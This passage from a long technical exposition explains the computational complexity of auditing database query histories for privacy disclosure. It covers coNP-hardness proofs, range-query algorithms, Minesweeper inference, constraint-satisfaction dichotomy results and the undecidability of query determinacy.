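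The answer is that auditing stays coNP-complete even if every history is truthful and the auditor holds the data. To prove this, start from satisfiability with clauses of three parts. A clause is a condition such as "p or q or not r", which holds if at least one of its parts is true. Build a database and a history from the formula as follows:

- For each variable p, create two records, p and p̄, and a query p + p̄ = 1. This makes p̄ stand for "not p".
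- Create one record v, which all the clauses share.
- For each clause with parts a, b and c, create three records s₁, s₂ and s₃ that appear in no other query, and a query a + b + c + v + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 4.

The records s₁, s₂ and s₃ are slack bits, which fill up the total. Their sum is between 0 and 3, so a, b, c and v must sum to between 1 and 4. The slack bits can therefore be chosen to satisfy the equation exactly when at least one of a, b, c and v is 1.

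If v = 1, a dataset can match the answer to every clause query whichever variables are true. If v = 0, each clause needs at least one true literal, so a consistent dataset with v = 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. So v is 1 in every consistent dataset, and the history discloses it, exactly when the formula has no solution.

Each of these histories could come from a real database where v is 1, every variable is false, and the slack bits bring each clause's total to 4. Having the data gives the auditor no advantage, because anyone can write down this dataset directly from the formula. If a fast auditing method needed the data as an extra input, someone testing a formula could supply this dataset and read off the answer.

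The same construction shows that it is also hard to check whether the history exposes anybody. Suppose each clause has three different variables, and v = 1. Each variable can then be true or false, and a clause can have any one part true and any two slack bits equal to 1. So every record except v is 0 in some consistent dataset and 1 in another, and the history exposes somebody only if it exposes v. The construction doesn't need large groups or a long history. A formula with N variables and M clauses gives 2N + 3M + 1 records and N + M queries, and no query covers more than seven records.

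### The construction on two small formulas

The smallest formula without a solution is "p and not p". It has two clauses of one part each, and a one-part clause needs only one slack bit and a total of 2. The history is:

- p + v + s = 2
- p̄ + v + s′ = 2
- p + p̄ = 1

If v were 0, the first answer would require p = 1 and the second p̄ = 1, but the third allows only one of them. So v = 1. Two datasets remain:

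| | p | p̄ | v | s | s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dataset B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two solutions differ on every record except v. If the records were five patients, the user would know that v is ill but would not be certain about any of the others. If the second clause were also "p" instead of "not p", the second query would be p + v + s′ = 2. Then v could be 0, with p, s and s′ all 1, and the history would not disclose v.

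Linear programming with rounding detects the disclosure in the first formula. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2v + s + s′ = 3. Since s and s′ are each at most 1, v is at least ½, which rounds up to 1.

This method fails on a slightly larger formula with four clauses: "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q". Each of the four ways to choose p and q violates one clause, so the formula has no solution and the history discloses v. A clause of two parts needs two slack bits and a total of 3, so there are 13 records and six queries. If fractions are allowed, we can set p, p̄, q and q̄ to ½, v to 0 and all eight slack bits to 1. Each clause query then gives ½ + ½ + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3. The linear programs therefore give v a range of 0 to 1, which rounding cannot narrow.

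The same happens for every formula whose clauses have three parts. With all the variables at ½ and v at 0, a clause's slack bits must add up to 2½, which is possible with three bits. Linear programming gives the same range for v whether or not the formula has a solution, so it can't distinguish these histories.

An exact check has to search through combinations. This is easy for 13 records, since there are only 8,192 possible datasets. Li and colleagues noted in 2002 that integer programming software, which can find whole-number solutions without trying every combination, could often handle hundreds or thousands of variables. They thought attackers would benefit from it more than auditors. An attacker can devote a whole computer to one set of queries, whereas an auditor has to check the histories of all users, and if the auditing is online, the users are waiting for answers.

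### Pairs and ranges

Checking becomes easy again if every count covers two people. A count of 0 or 2 then reveals both values, and a count of 1 means that they are opposite. If lines again join the queried pairs, a single count of 0 or 2 exposes everyone in that connected part of the drawing, because the user can work out one value after another along the lines. If all the counts in a connected part are 1, switching every value in it leaves the answers unchanged, so they expose nobody there. Jonsson and Krokhin's reduction already works with groups of three.

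A more useful restriction is to one-dimensional ranges, where every query counts the yeses among consecutive records. Kleinberg and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for this case. Li and colleagues proved that auditing takes polynomial time even when the values are whole numbers within any limits, because linear programming gives exact answers here. Each record's smallest and largest values occur at corners of the region defined by the equations and limits, and the corners have whole-number coordinates when every row of the query matrix has its 1s next to each other.

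An auditor who holds the data can use a simpler check for yes-or-no values. The auditor places points 0 to n on a line, with record j between points j − 1 and j.

1. If record j is 1, draw an arrow from point j − 1 to point j. If it is 0, draw the arrow from j to j − 1.
2. For every answered count of records a to b, join points a − 1 and b with a link that can be followed both ways.
3. The history discloses record j exactly when j's arrow is part of a loop, so that someone who follows the arrow can get back to where it started along other arrows and links.

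Suppose five patients have values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The hospital has said that exactly one of patients 1 to 3 is ill and that exactly three of patients 2 to 5 are. The links join points 0 and 3, and points 1 and 5. From point 1, patient 1's arrow leads to 0, the link leads to 3, the arrows of patients 4 and 5 lead to 5, and the other link leads back to 1. This path is a loop, so the history discloses that patient 1 is healthy and that patients 4 and 5 are ill. The arrows of patients 2 and 3 both lead to point 2, and nothing leads out of it, so their values stay hidden.

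The user could reach the same conclusion directly. At most one of patients 2 and 3 is ill, so a count of three among patients 2 to 5 means that patients 4 and 5 are both ill, along with exactly one of patients 2 and 3. Patient 1 must therefore be healthy. Elimination does not reveal this, because no linear combination of the rows (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) is a unit vector.

To see why the loop test is exact, take any other dataset consistent with the answers. Let Pⱼ be the number of yeses among the first j records in the real data, and let Dⱼ be the same count in the other dataset minus Pⱼ. Linked points have equal D because both datasets give the same answer for the range between them. D never rises along an arrow, because a 1 can only change to a 0 and a 0 only to a 1. A loop returns D to its starting value, so D cannot fall along any arrow on the loop either. Every record whose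 arrow is on the loop therefore has the same value in both datasets.

If record j's arrow is not on a loop, the set of points reachable from its tip does not include its starting point. Switching the value of every record whose arrow enters this set from outside, including record j, gives a consistent dataset in which record j has the opposite value. If point 0 is outside the set, the switch lowers the running count by 1 at every point inside and leaves it unchanged outside. If point 0 is inside, the switch leaves the running count unchanged inside and raises it by 1 at every point outside. No link has one end inside and one end outside, so the running count changes by the same amount at both ends of every link, and every answer stays the same.

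Standard algorithms find all the arrows on loops in time proportional to n + m, for n records and m queries. The real data helps greatly here, but it gives no such advantage for arbitrary groups.

### Blocks, Minesweeper and published tables

Rectangular blocks in a table, such as an age range crossed with an income range, are easy to check, like ranges on a line, when the protected values are ordinary numbers without limits. In *Precisely Answering Multi-dimensional Range Queries without Privacy Breaches*, Wang, Li and colleagues give a table of six salary adjustments in which every query covers an even number of cells. The total of all six is $1,500, and four totals of neighbouring pairs add up to $2,500. Those pairs include Bob's adjustment for 2002 three times and every other cell once, so the $1,000 difference is twice Bob's adjustment. Elimination finds such combinations in polynomial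 time whatever the shape of the blocks.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that auditing two-dimensional ranges is NP-hard when the values are yes or no. Minesweeper is a familiar example of such an audit. Each cell a player uncovers shows how many of its eight neighbours hide mines. The uncovered cell has no mine, so the number is the count for a 3×3 block of yes-or-no values. When the player works out what a covered cell contains, the clues have fully disclosed a protected value.

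The objection about truthful answers also arose in research on Minesweeper. In 2000, Kaye proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any arrangement of mines fits a set of clues. But as *A Phase Transition in Minesweeper* (2020) points out, a player already knows that some arrangement fits and needs to know whether the clues determine any cell. In 2011, Scott, Stege and van Rooij published a proof that this inference problem is coNP-complete.

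In *Complexity of Planar Graph Orientation Consistency, Promise-Inference, and Uniqueness*, Hendrickson and Tockman (2024) found and repaired a gap in the 2011 proof, which builds logic gates out of clues. The proof's OR gate has inputs u and v and contains a cell that hides a mine only if both inputs are true. If other parts of the formula prevent u and v from being true together, the player can deduce that this cell is safe, even when the formula has a solution. The board then contains a disclosure unrelated to the question the proof is meant to encode.

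In the repaired proof, the final output can take any value the formula allows, so some arrangement always exists. If the formula has no solution, the output must be false. If it has one, every gate can take every combination of input values, and the player can deduce nothing new. Some gates still contain cells that are safe for local reasons. Hendrickson and Tockman design these cells so that uncovering them gives the player no further information, and uncover them in advance.

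They also studied an auditor who knows where all the mines are and must decide whether the player can finish the game without guessing. This is coNP-complete too, even when the player has uncovered only one cell. McPhail had earlier shown, in a result described in the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, that when one arrangement that fits the clues is known, deciding whether a second one exists is NP-complete. As with sums over arbitrary groups, knowing the true answer does not make it easy to rule out others.

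Statistical agencies face a similar jump in difficulty when they publish the totals of a table of counts. In a two-way table, such as district by illness, network flow methods give the exact range of possible values for each cell. If the totals are whole numbers, so are the ends of the range, and rounding causes no errors. In a three-way table, deciding whether the published totals fix a given cell is coNP-complete, even if one side has only three categories, according to *Theory and Applications of N-Fold Integer Programming* (2009). The problem can be solved in polynomial time if two sides have a fixed size and only the third can grow.

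### An approximate auditor

Li and colleagues call an auditor pessimistic if it may raise false alarms but never misses a disclosure, and optimistic if it may miss disclosures but never raises a false alarm. For example, an auditor that runs the linear programs as if fractions were allowed is optimistic.

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a pessimistic auditor for yes-or-no values. The trace of a record is the set of answered queries that cover it. Their theorem, as Shmatikov states it, is that a history discloses nobody's value if every record has a partner with the same trace and the opposite value. The proof swaps the values of two partners. If Ann is ill and Ben is healthy, and every query that counts one of them also counts the other, then swapping their values leaves every answer unchanged. Since everyone has such a partner, everyone's value differs in some dataset consistent with the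 answers.

Checking the condition is quick, taking time proportional to the number of records. The auditor groups records that share a trace into classes, starting with one class that contains every record. A new query splits each class into the records it covers and the records it doesn't. The auditor answers if every resulting class contains at least one 0 and one 1, and refuses otherwise.

Suppose there are eight patients, and the odd-numbered ones are ill. A user asks how many of patients 1 to 4 are ill, then how many of patients 3 to 6 are, and the answer to both is 2. These queries divide the patients into the classes {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8}. Each class has one ill and one healthy patient, so the auditor releases both answers. The user then asks how many of patients 2 and 3 are ill. Answering would separate patient 2 from patient 1 and patient 3 from patient 4, leaving all four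 without partners, so the auditor refuses.

The refusal is unnecessary. The answer would have been 1, and each of the three counts would be exactly half the size of its group. Making every ill patient healthy and every healthy patient ill would leave all three answers the same, so the history would disclose nobody's diagnosis. The trace condition covers only swaps between two people, not changes that involve more people at once.

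The auditor can be stricter still. If a database holds one ill patient, one healthy patient and a third who may be either, and a user asks about the first two, the auditor refuses because an answer would leave the third patient, whom the question does not concern, alone in a class.

This restriction is serious when the condition is rare, because every class needs at least one ill person. If ten patients in a thousand are ill, the auditor can never divide the thousand into more than ten classes. Each answered query covers whole classes, so a user could calculate every answer the auditor will ever release from at most ten counts, one per class.

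Li and colleagues extended the idea to numbers such as salaries. Here, a partner must share the record's trace and have a value that differs from the record's by at least the owner's tolerance. Their auditor links every two records that could be partners. When it answers a query, it removes the links between records the query covers and records it doesn't, and it stops before any record loses its last link. Auditing m queries takes time proportional to mn², the same as Audit Expert, although this method protects against disclosing narrow ranges as well as exact values.

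The trace condition does not prevent partial disclosure of yes-or-no values. If nine of the ten people in a class are ill, all ten have a partner and the auditor will release the count. A user who learns the count and knows nothing else about the ten can conclude that each has a 90% probability of being ill. The auditor's refusals also depend on the real values, so in online auditing a user may learn something from a refusal.

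## Which kinds of question about limited sets of values stay easy to check?

Counts of yes-or-no values are hard to audit, but some other statistics on the same data are easy. Jonsson and Krokhin found a general test for distinguishing the hard kinds of query from the easy ones. It applies to any kind of query, as long as the protected value, such as a diagnosis, blood group or exam grade, has finitely many possibilities.

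### Answers as conditions

A constraint satisfaction problem is the task of giving values to variables so that every condition in a list holds. In Sudoku, for example, each empty square is a variable with nine possible values, and the conditions forbid repeats in any row, column or block.

A query history can be written as a constraint satisfaction problem in which each record is a variable and each answer is a condition that allows only some combinations of values. Suppose patients have severity grades from 1 to 3, and a hospital reports that the highest grade among patients 1 and 2 is 2. This answer allows the grade pairs (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). Each solution to the problem is a dataset consistent with every answer, and the history fully discloses a patient's grade if that grade is the same in every solution.

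A kind of query corresponds to the set of conditions that its answers can impose. For queries that ask for the highest grade in a group, the set has one condition for each combination of group size and answer. Jonsson and Krokhin ask which sets have a fast algorithm that can audit every history built from their conditions.

An auditor can find out what a user knows about record v by taking each permitted value d in turn, adding the condition v = d, and searching for a solution. The user cannot rule out the values for which a solution exists. With three grades this takes three searches, so auditing is easy if the search stays easy after one record's value has been fixed. Auditing is hard if it is hard to tell whether a list of conditions has any solution. This follows from the previous section's argument for sums, which uses an extra record that no query covers and works for every kind of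 query.

### Combining datasets

The difficulty of the search depends on how solutions can be combined. A polymorphism is an operation that merges several datasets, record by record, into one that always meets every condition the originals all met.

For questions about the highest grade in a group, taking the larger entry for each patient is a polymorphism. Suppose the highest grade among patients 1 and 2 is 3, and so is the highest among patients 2 and 3. The datasets (3,1,3) and (1,3,2) both fit these answers, and taking the larger entries gives (3,3,3), which also fits. The merged dataset always fits, because none of its entries exceeds its group's answer and any patient whose grade equalled the answer in either dataset still has that grade. Taking the smaller entries instead gives (1,1,2), which fits neither answer.

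This polymorphism explains why the extreme-element test for maxima works. Consistent datasets can always be merged by taking the higher value in each place, so one of them is highest in every place, and the test starts from that one. For grades, the test must also check for a highest grade of 1, which exposes the whole group because no lower grade exists.

When the values are unlimited, totals have a different polymorphism, which adds the first and third of three consistent datasets and subtracts the second. A group whose total is a in all three has total a − a + a = a in the result. But with yes-or-no values, this operation can produce a value that isn't permitted, since 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. Replacing the 2 with its remainder after division by 2 gives a permitted value, 0, but changes the total.

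That change does no harm if the database reports only whether each count is odd or even, because the combination is then a polymorphism and elimination works using remainders after division by 2. In the earlier example, the counts x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1 disclosed all four patients' diagnoses. If the hospital says only that all three counts are odd, the last two imply that x and y are equal, so w must be 1. The others could be x = y = 0 and z = 1, or x = y = 1 and z = 0. Elimination finds w, the only diagnosis that these weaker answers disclose.

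Another example, from Barto, Krokhin and Willard's *Polymorphisms, and How to Use Them*, is the majority operation, which takes three yes-or-no datasets and keeps the value that appears at least twice in each place. It preserves every condition on two records, such as "at least one of Ann and Ben is ill". At most one of the three datasets differs from the majority on Ann, and at most one on Ben, so at least one matches it on both. That dataset meets the condition, so the majority does too. The operation can fail on conditions about three records. The datasets (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) all meet "not all three are ill", but their majority is (1,1,1).

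A kind of query with few polymorphisms is hard to audit. Jonsson and Krokhin prove that if every polymorphism of one finite set of conditions is also a polymorphism of another, auditing the second set is no harder than auditing the first, because the first set's conditions can reproduce every condition in the second with the help of extra records. In the extreme case, the only polymorphisms are projections, which return one of the original datasets unchanged. On yes-or-no data, such a set can reproduce any condition.

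### The complete answer for yes-or-no data

For yes-or-no values, auditing takes polynomial time if every condition has at least one of these polymorphisms in common:

- the larger entry in each place (1 if either dataset has a 1);
- the smaller entry in each place (1 if both have a 1);
- the majority of three datasets;
- the remainder operation x − y + z, which gives 1 if an odd number of the three entries are 1.

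Checking is also easy if the all-0 dataset and the all-1 dataset both fit every possible condition, because then no history can disclose anything. In all other cases, Jonsson and Krokhin show that auditing is coNP-complete. The list of easy cases is short because, by a known theorem, any set of conditions on yes-or-no values either has only projections as polymorphisms or has at least one of seven basic operations as a polymorphism. These seven are the four above, the two that replace everything with 0 or with 1, and the one that switches every value.

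Counts fail every test. Suppose exactly one of three patients is ill, so the consistent datasets are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Taking the larger entry in each position of the first two datasets gives two ill patients, and taking the smaller entry gives none. Taking the majority in each position across all three datasets also gives none, and the remainder operation gives three.

Finding a dataset that fits the history can be trivial even when auditing is hard. Suppose each answer concerns the protected record v and three other records, and means that either exactly one of those three is 1 or all four are 1. The all-1 dataset fits any such history. But v can be 0 only if the other records can be set so that every triple contains exactly one 1, so checking whether the history discloses v means solving one-in-three satisfiability.

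The classification can also make a kind of query look harder to audit than it is when the answers are truthful. Suppose a hospital answers only questions of the form "Do these patients all have the same diagnosis?" Deciding whether any dataset fits a list of such answers is NP-complete, so the theorem classes the auditing problem as coNP-complete. But switching every diagnosis in the real database leaves all the answers unchanged, so truthful answers never disclose anyone's diagnosis and the auditor can release them all. The problem is hard only because the definition counts histories that fit no dataset as disclosures. On yes-or-no data, this happens only with queries whose answers stay the same when every value is switched. In every other hard case, the conditions can reproduce the four-record condition above, or its mirror image with 0 and 1 exchanged, and those histories always fit a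 known dataset.

### Verdicts for common statistics

Jonsson and Krokhin apply their results to the statistics that databases usually offer:

| Query | Permitted values | Auditing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Any finite set | Easy | Taking the larger entries preserves every maximum |
| Minimum | Any finite set | Easy | Taking the smaller entries preserves every minimum |
| Maximum and minimum in one history | 0 and 1 | coNP-complete | "Maximum 1" means "at least one yes" and "minimum 0" means "at least one no", which is enough to express satisfiability |
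| Total or arithmetic mean | 0 and 1 | coNP-complete | A total of 1 over three records expresses one-in-three satisfiability |
| Total modulo the number of values | 0, 1, …, d − 1 | Easy | The operation x − y + z preserves every remainder |
| Median | 0 and 1 | coNP-complete | Medians of five records can imitate maxima and minima |
| Geometric mean | 0 and 1 | Easy | It equals the minimum, since a single 0 makes the product 0 |
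| Geometric mean | 1 and 2 | coNP-complete | The product shows how many 2s there are, as a total would |
| Harmonic mean | 1 and 2 | coNP-complete | The sum of the reciprocals also shows how many 2s there are |

Allowing more values does not make histories of totals easier to check. If three non-negative whole numbers add up to 1, one of them is 1 and the others are 0, so the same hard histories exist for grades from 0 to 10. Chin showed that histories mixing maxima and minima are easy to check when the values are real numbers that are all different. That result does not cover yes-or-no values, because a database of them with more than two records must contain repeats.

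For geometric means, the permitted values matter as much as the formula. If three records can each be 1 or 2, a geometric mean of ∛2 means that their product is 2, so exactly one record is 2. If the permitted values are 0 and 1, a mean of 1 means that every record is 1, while a mean of 0 means only that at least one record is 0.

Jonsson and Krokhin's conclusion about medians is correct, but their argument for it is not. The argument assumes that auditing is hard for medians of three yes-or-no values. A median of 1 among three records means that at least two of them are 1, that is, every pair contains a 1. These are conditions on pairs, so the majority operation preserves them and auditing is easy. For example, if the median of a, b and c is 1 and the median of b, c and f is 0, then b and c cannot both be 1, so a = 1 and f = 0. A fast algorithm will find this.

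Medians of five records are hard to check. If the user knows that two records are 1, perhaps from a pair of answers like those, then the median of those two records and x, y and z is 1 exactly when at least one of x, y and z is 1, so it equals their maximum. If the two known records are 0, the median is 0 exactly when at least one of x, y and z is 0, so it equals their minimum. A history can include both kinds of median, and checking histories that mix maxima and minima is coNP-complete.

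### Narrowing a value to K possibilities

A record's value is fully disclosed when the answers leave only one possibility. In K-auditing, the auditor asks whether the answers narrow a record to at most k possible values, for any k up to a fixed K. For yes-or-no data only K = 1 is interesting, but for a diagnosis with ten possibilities, an auditor may want to know if a user has narrowed it to three.

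The difficulty can jump from one K to another. In a simplified version of Jonsson and Krokhin's example, records take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each condition involves three records a, b and v. It requires either that a and b differ and v is 2, or that none of the three is 2.

Any network of points and lines can be turned into a history by making each point a record and, for each line between points a and b, imposing the condition on a, b and v, with the same v every time. Every dataset made up of 0s and 1s satisfies all the conditions, so v can always be 0 or 1 and the history never discloses it fully. But v can be 2 only if the two ends of every line have different values. This requires colouring the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, and deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-complete. Checking whether v has been narrowed to two values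 is therefore coNP-complete, although the check for K = 1 is trivial.

Jonsson and Krokhin prove that such a jump is possible for any number of values d ≥ 3 and any K from 1 to d − 2. It can't happen from d − 1 to d, because a record with d permitted values always has at most d possibilities.

Jonsson and Krokhin explain the jump with a general theorem about polymorphisms that act on a single dataset. In the example, replacing every 2 with a 0, or every 2 with a 1, turns any consistent dataset into another. So a record that could be 2 could also be 0 or 1, and an auditor checking for full disclosure never needs to test the value 2. A value b is higher than a if one of these operations turns a into b and none turns b into a. They show that K-auditing takes polynomial time exactly when, for every value with at most K higher values, finding a solution is still easy after fixing a record at that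 value. In these cases, the algorithm also lists the possible values.

The jump in difficulty disappears if a history can include any individual values that the user already knows. An operation that changes a value d would then violate the condition that a known record equals d. No value is higher than another, the auditor has to test them all, and the difficulty is the same for every K. Maxima, minima and totals with remainders stay easy for every K even when the user knows some values.

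K-auditing counts the remaining possibilities but ignores how likely they are. Suppose a user knows that each of n nurses works on a different one of n wards, and knows which wards each nurse is qualified for. A matching algorithm can quickly list the wards where a particular nurse might be. If all arrangements are equally likely, finding the probability of each ward involves counting the arrangements. That number is the permanent of the table of qualifications, with 1 for qualified and 0 for not. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Leslie Valiant showed that computing the permanent of a table of 0s and 1s is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. So an auditor can have a fast way to find the possibilities but no known fast way to compute their exact probabilities.

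### What the dichotomy theorem settled

The 2008 classification was incomplete for values with more than three possibilities. Jonsson and Krokhin proved that auditing is easy exactly when certain constraint satisfaction problems are easy, and coNP-complete if one of them is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete, and a constraint satisfaction problem of that kind could have produced a kind of query whose auditing was neither easy nor coNP-complete.

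Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured that there are no intermediate cases among constraint satisfaction problems with a fixed finite set of values and a fixed finite set of conditions. Thomas Schaefer had already proved this for two values in 1978, and Andrei Bulatov later proved it for three. The classification of yes-or-no data and the verdicts in the table therefore never depended on the conjecture.

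In 2017, Bulatov (2017), in *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs*, and Zhuk (2017), in *A Proof of CSP Dichotomy Conjecture*, independently proved the full conjecture. The dividing line is whether the conditions have a weak near-unanimity polymorphism. This is an operation w on two or more datasets whose result does not depend on which input is the odd one out:

w(y, x, …, x) = w(x, y, x, …, x) = … = w(x, …, x, y).

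Taking the larger entry, the smaller entry or the majority qualifies. For totals modulo d, adding d + 1 datasets and taking remainders works, because a group's total of a becomes (d + 1)a, which has the same remainder as a. A projection onto the first dataset does not qualify, since it returns y only when y comes first.

Earlier work had already shown that the problem is NP-complete when no such operation exists, and the new part was an algorithm for all the remaining cases. Zhuk (2024) describes his version in *A simplified proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture and XY-symmetric operations*. It first deletes values that conflict with the conditions on nearby variables. It then looks for a "strong" subset of some variable's remaining values and discards that variable's other values. A subset is strong if, whenever the problem has a solution, it has one that uses a value from that subset. When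 no strong subsets are left, the rest of the problem can be approximated by linear equations in modular arithmetic. The algorithm adds equations until it finds a solution or shows that there is none.

Together with Jonsson and Krokhin's theorem, this means that for every finite set of permitted values, every finite set of conditions and every K, K-auditing is either in P or coNP-complete. It is in P if, for each value d that the auditor has to test, the conditions have a weak near-unanimity polymorphism that returns d when all its inputs are d. If they lack such a polymorphism for even one of these values, K-auditing is coNP-complete. The only remaining assumption is P ≠ NP.

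Maximum queries over groups of every size form an infinite set of conditions. Zhuk (2018), in *A modification of the CSP algorithm for infinite languages*, extended the theorem to infinite sets and noted that Bulatov's algorithm also covers them. But the theorem measures running time against the length of an input that lists every combination each condition allows. For the answer "at least one of these 30 patients is ill", that list has 2³⁰ − 1 rows, more than a billion, so an algorithm that is fast by this measure may be impractical for large groups. Maxima, minima and totals with remainders avoid the problem because they have algorithms that work directly from the group and the answer.

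The number of permitted values matters even more. The theorem treats that number as fixed while the history grows, but Barto, Hadek and Zhuk (2026) point out in *Toward a Uniform Algorithm and Uniform Reduction for Constraint Problems* that the running time of both 2017 algorithms is exponential in it. This hardly matters for blood groups, which are few, but it does for salaries in whole thousands.

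A simpler algorithm works for all the easy cases with up to seven values. Like the auditor's basic method, it tries each value for each variable, and it deletes the value if a quick check fails. The check combines linear programming, which allows fractions, with solving equations in whole numbers, which allows negative numbers. It never rejects a possible value, so the auditor would never raise a false alarm. With eight values, it can fail to reject an impossible one, and the auditor could then miss a disclosure. The known counterexample uses the eight symmetries of a square as its values. Barto and colleagues found a stronger check that handles this example, but nobody has yet found a single algorithm that is fast for every easy case, regardless of the number of values.

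## What happens when users may ask any question the database language allows?

The histories examined so far consist of statistics about groups in a fixed list of records, but most databases accept many more kinds of query. In SQL, the standard database language, a user can look up rows, combine tables, set conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and use the result of one query inside another. The protected information can also be larger than one person's entry, such as the list of all employees with their salaries. The owner specifies this information with a secret query, whose answer users must not learn.

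Chirkova and Yu (2014), in *Obtaining Information about Queries Behind Views and Dependencies*, describe a company with a table of names, departments and salaries. Some users may see who works in each department and which salaries each department pays, but not who earns what. If the first list contains only "John Doe, sales" and the second only "sales, $50,000", then John Doe earns $50,000 in every database that would produce these two lists, so they fully disclose his salary. If a colleague joins sales at $60,000, the answers to the same two questions no longer reveal who earns which amount.

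The example separates two problems:

- **Auditing the answers.** Given the queries and the answers that the database returned, is the secret the same in every consistent dataset?
- **Auditing the queries.** Given the queries alone, what could their answers disclose, whatever the database contains?

A company that grants permissions in advance, over data that changes every day, has to audit the queries alone. For totals of unbounded numbers, this is the same problem as auditing the queries with their answers, because Audit Expert's test doesn't use the answers. The two problems differ for John Doe's company, where the two permitted questions expose salaries in some states of the database but not in others.

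### Why no algorithm can audit general queries

Two queries are equivalent if they give the same answer on every database. For general relational queries, which may use "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every", no algorithm can decide equivalence. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

A table called Log can store a record of a run of any computer program P, with each row giving a step number, a position in memory and the symbol stored there. A relational query can check whether Log holds a correct record of a complete run, in which the first step matches P's starting state, each later step follows from the one before by P's rules, and the last step is a halt. If P eventually stops, some database passes this check. Otherwise, no finite table can hold a complete run, so the check is equivalent to a query that always returns "no". An algorithm that decides whether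 two queries are equivalent could therefore determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

The same check shows that no auditor can always decide whether an answer discloses a protected value. Suppose a user asks a hospital whether it is true that either Log holds a complete run of P or Ann has cancer. Ann does have cancer, so the truthful answer is "yes". If P runs forever, the first condition is false in every database, so Ann has cancer in every dataset consistent with the answer. If P stops, a dataset with the complete run and a healthy Ann also gives "yes". The answer therefore discloses Ann's diagnosis exactly when P runs forever. The auditor can read Ann's record, but that does not help it decide what the user can rule out.

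Auditing the queries fails in the same way. Consider a query that lists the cancer patients if Log holds a complete run of P, and returns nothing otherwise. It discloses the list on some database exactly when P stops. Nash, Segoufin and Vianu (2010) use similar conditional queries in *Views and Queries* to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a set of general queries discloses a secret on every database.

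In 1990 Bhavani Thuraisingham had proved a similar result for the inference problem in database security, which is to determine whether users can deduce protected data from data they are allowed to see. The general problem is unsolvable. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, has remarked that if a query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure for recognising a differencing attack, the kind of subtraction that exposed Dodd's salary. Suppose one query counts all the cancer patients and a second does the same but leaves out Ann if Log holds a complete run of P. Subtracting the second count from the first can isolate Ann only if P stops.

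These proofs depend on databases having no size limit. If the owner fixes a maximum number of rows and a finite list of permitted values, an algorithm can check every possible database, however slowly. Even without a limit, a search through pairs of finite databases will eventually find two that fit the answers but have different values for the secret, if such a pair exists. An auditor can therefore always confirm that a safe history is safe, but the search may never end if the history discloses the secret.

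Auditing the queries can be harder even when the data are small and finite. *Beyond Verification* (2025) considers automated decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, that depend on yes-or-no facts about a person. An observer knows some of the facts and sees the decision. The decision leaks a sensitive fact about an applicant if everyone with the same known facts but without the sensitive one would have received a different decision. For a given applicant, this is a coNP question, because a single counterexample shows that the decision does not leak the fact. Deciding whether the procedure leaks a sensitive fact about at least one possible applicant is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a quick check succeeds?" Problems in the related class Π₂ᵖ have the form "for every x, is there a y such that a quick check succeeds?" Both classes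 contain all of NP and coNP, and most computer scientists believe that they are larger.

The hardness proof uses a decision procedure that approves every applicant who has the sensitive fact or for whom a formula φ is false. Approval reveals the sensitive fact only when an applicant's known facts make φ true regardless of their hidden facts. Deciding whether such an applicant can exist is the standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

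### Query determinacy

One response is to restrict the language to conjunctive queries. A conjunctive query finds combinations of rows that satisfy conditions joined by "and", and returns some of their columns, as in "names of patients who see a doctor who works in oncology". It cannot use "or", "not", "every" or a count. Checking whether two conjunctive queries return the same answer on every database is decidable, though NP-complete, so one might expect auditing them to be decidable too.

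Nash and colleagues say that a set of queries V determines a query Q if any two databases that give the same answers to V also give the same answer to Q. The answers to V then fully disclose the answer to Q, whatever the database contains. The query determinacy problem is to decide whether a given V determines a given Q.

Determinacy can be hard to see. Suppose a bank's table records who lent money to whom. The bank releases every pair of people joined by a chain of three loans and every pair joined by a chain of four, and wants to hide the pairs joined by a chain of five. The released lists determine the secret one, even though no combination of threes and fours adds up to five. Ann is five loans from Zoe exactly when Ann is four loans from some person p, and everyone who is three loans from p is four loans from Zoe.

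To see why, suppose first that a chain of five loans leads from Ann to Zoe, and let p be the last lender on it. Then Ann is four loans from p, and anyone three loans from p is four loans from Zoe, because p lent to Zoe. Conversely, suppose some p meets the condition, and let q be the first borrower on the chain from Ann to p. Then q is three loans from p, so by the condition q is four loans from Zoe, and Ann's loan to q makes a chain of five.

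The deduction uses the word "everyone", so it relies on rows absent from the lists as well as rows present in them. Nash and colleagues proved that conjunctive queries can determine another conjunctive query even when no conjunctive query over the released answers can compute it. Most researchers had assumed this was impossible.

They left open whether determinacy is decidable for conjunctive queries. Tomasz Gogacz and Jerzy Marcinkowski proved that it is undecidable, first for databases that may be infinite, in *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (2015), and then for finite databases, in *Red Spider Meets a Rainworm* (2016).

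The proof uses two copies of the database, one green and one red, that give the same answers to all the released queries. The process starts with green rows that match the secret query's pattern. For each answer that the green rows produce, it adds red rows that produce the same answer, with new values wherever the answer omits one. It then adds green rows to match the new red answers, and so on. If infinite databases are allowed, the released queries determine the secret exactly when this process eventually creates a red match for the secret query's pattern.

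For John Doe's company, the process starts from the green row (John Doe, sales, 50,000). The first list forces a red row (John Doe, sales, s), with an invented salary s, and the second forces a red row (n, sales, 50,000), with an invented name n. Every later row also contains an invented value, so no red row pairs John Doe with 50,000. The two lists therefore do not determine salaries.

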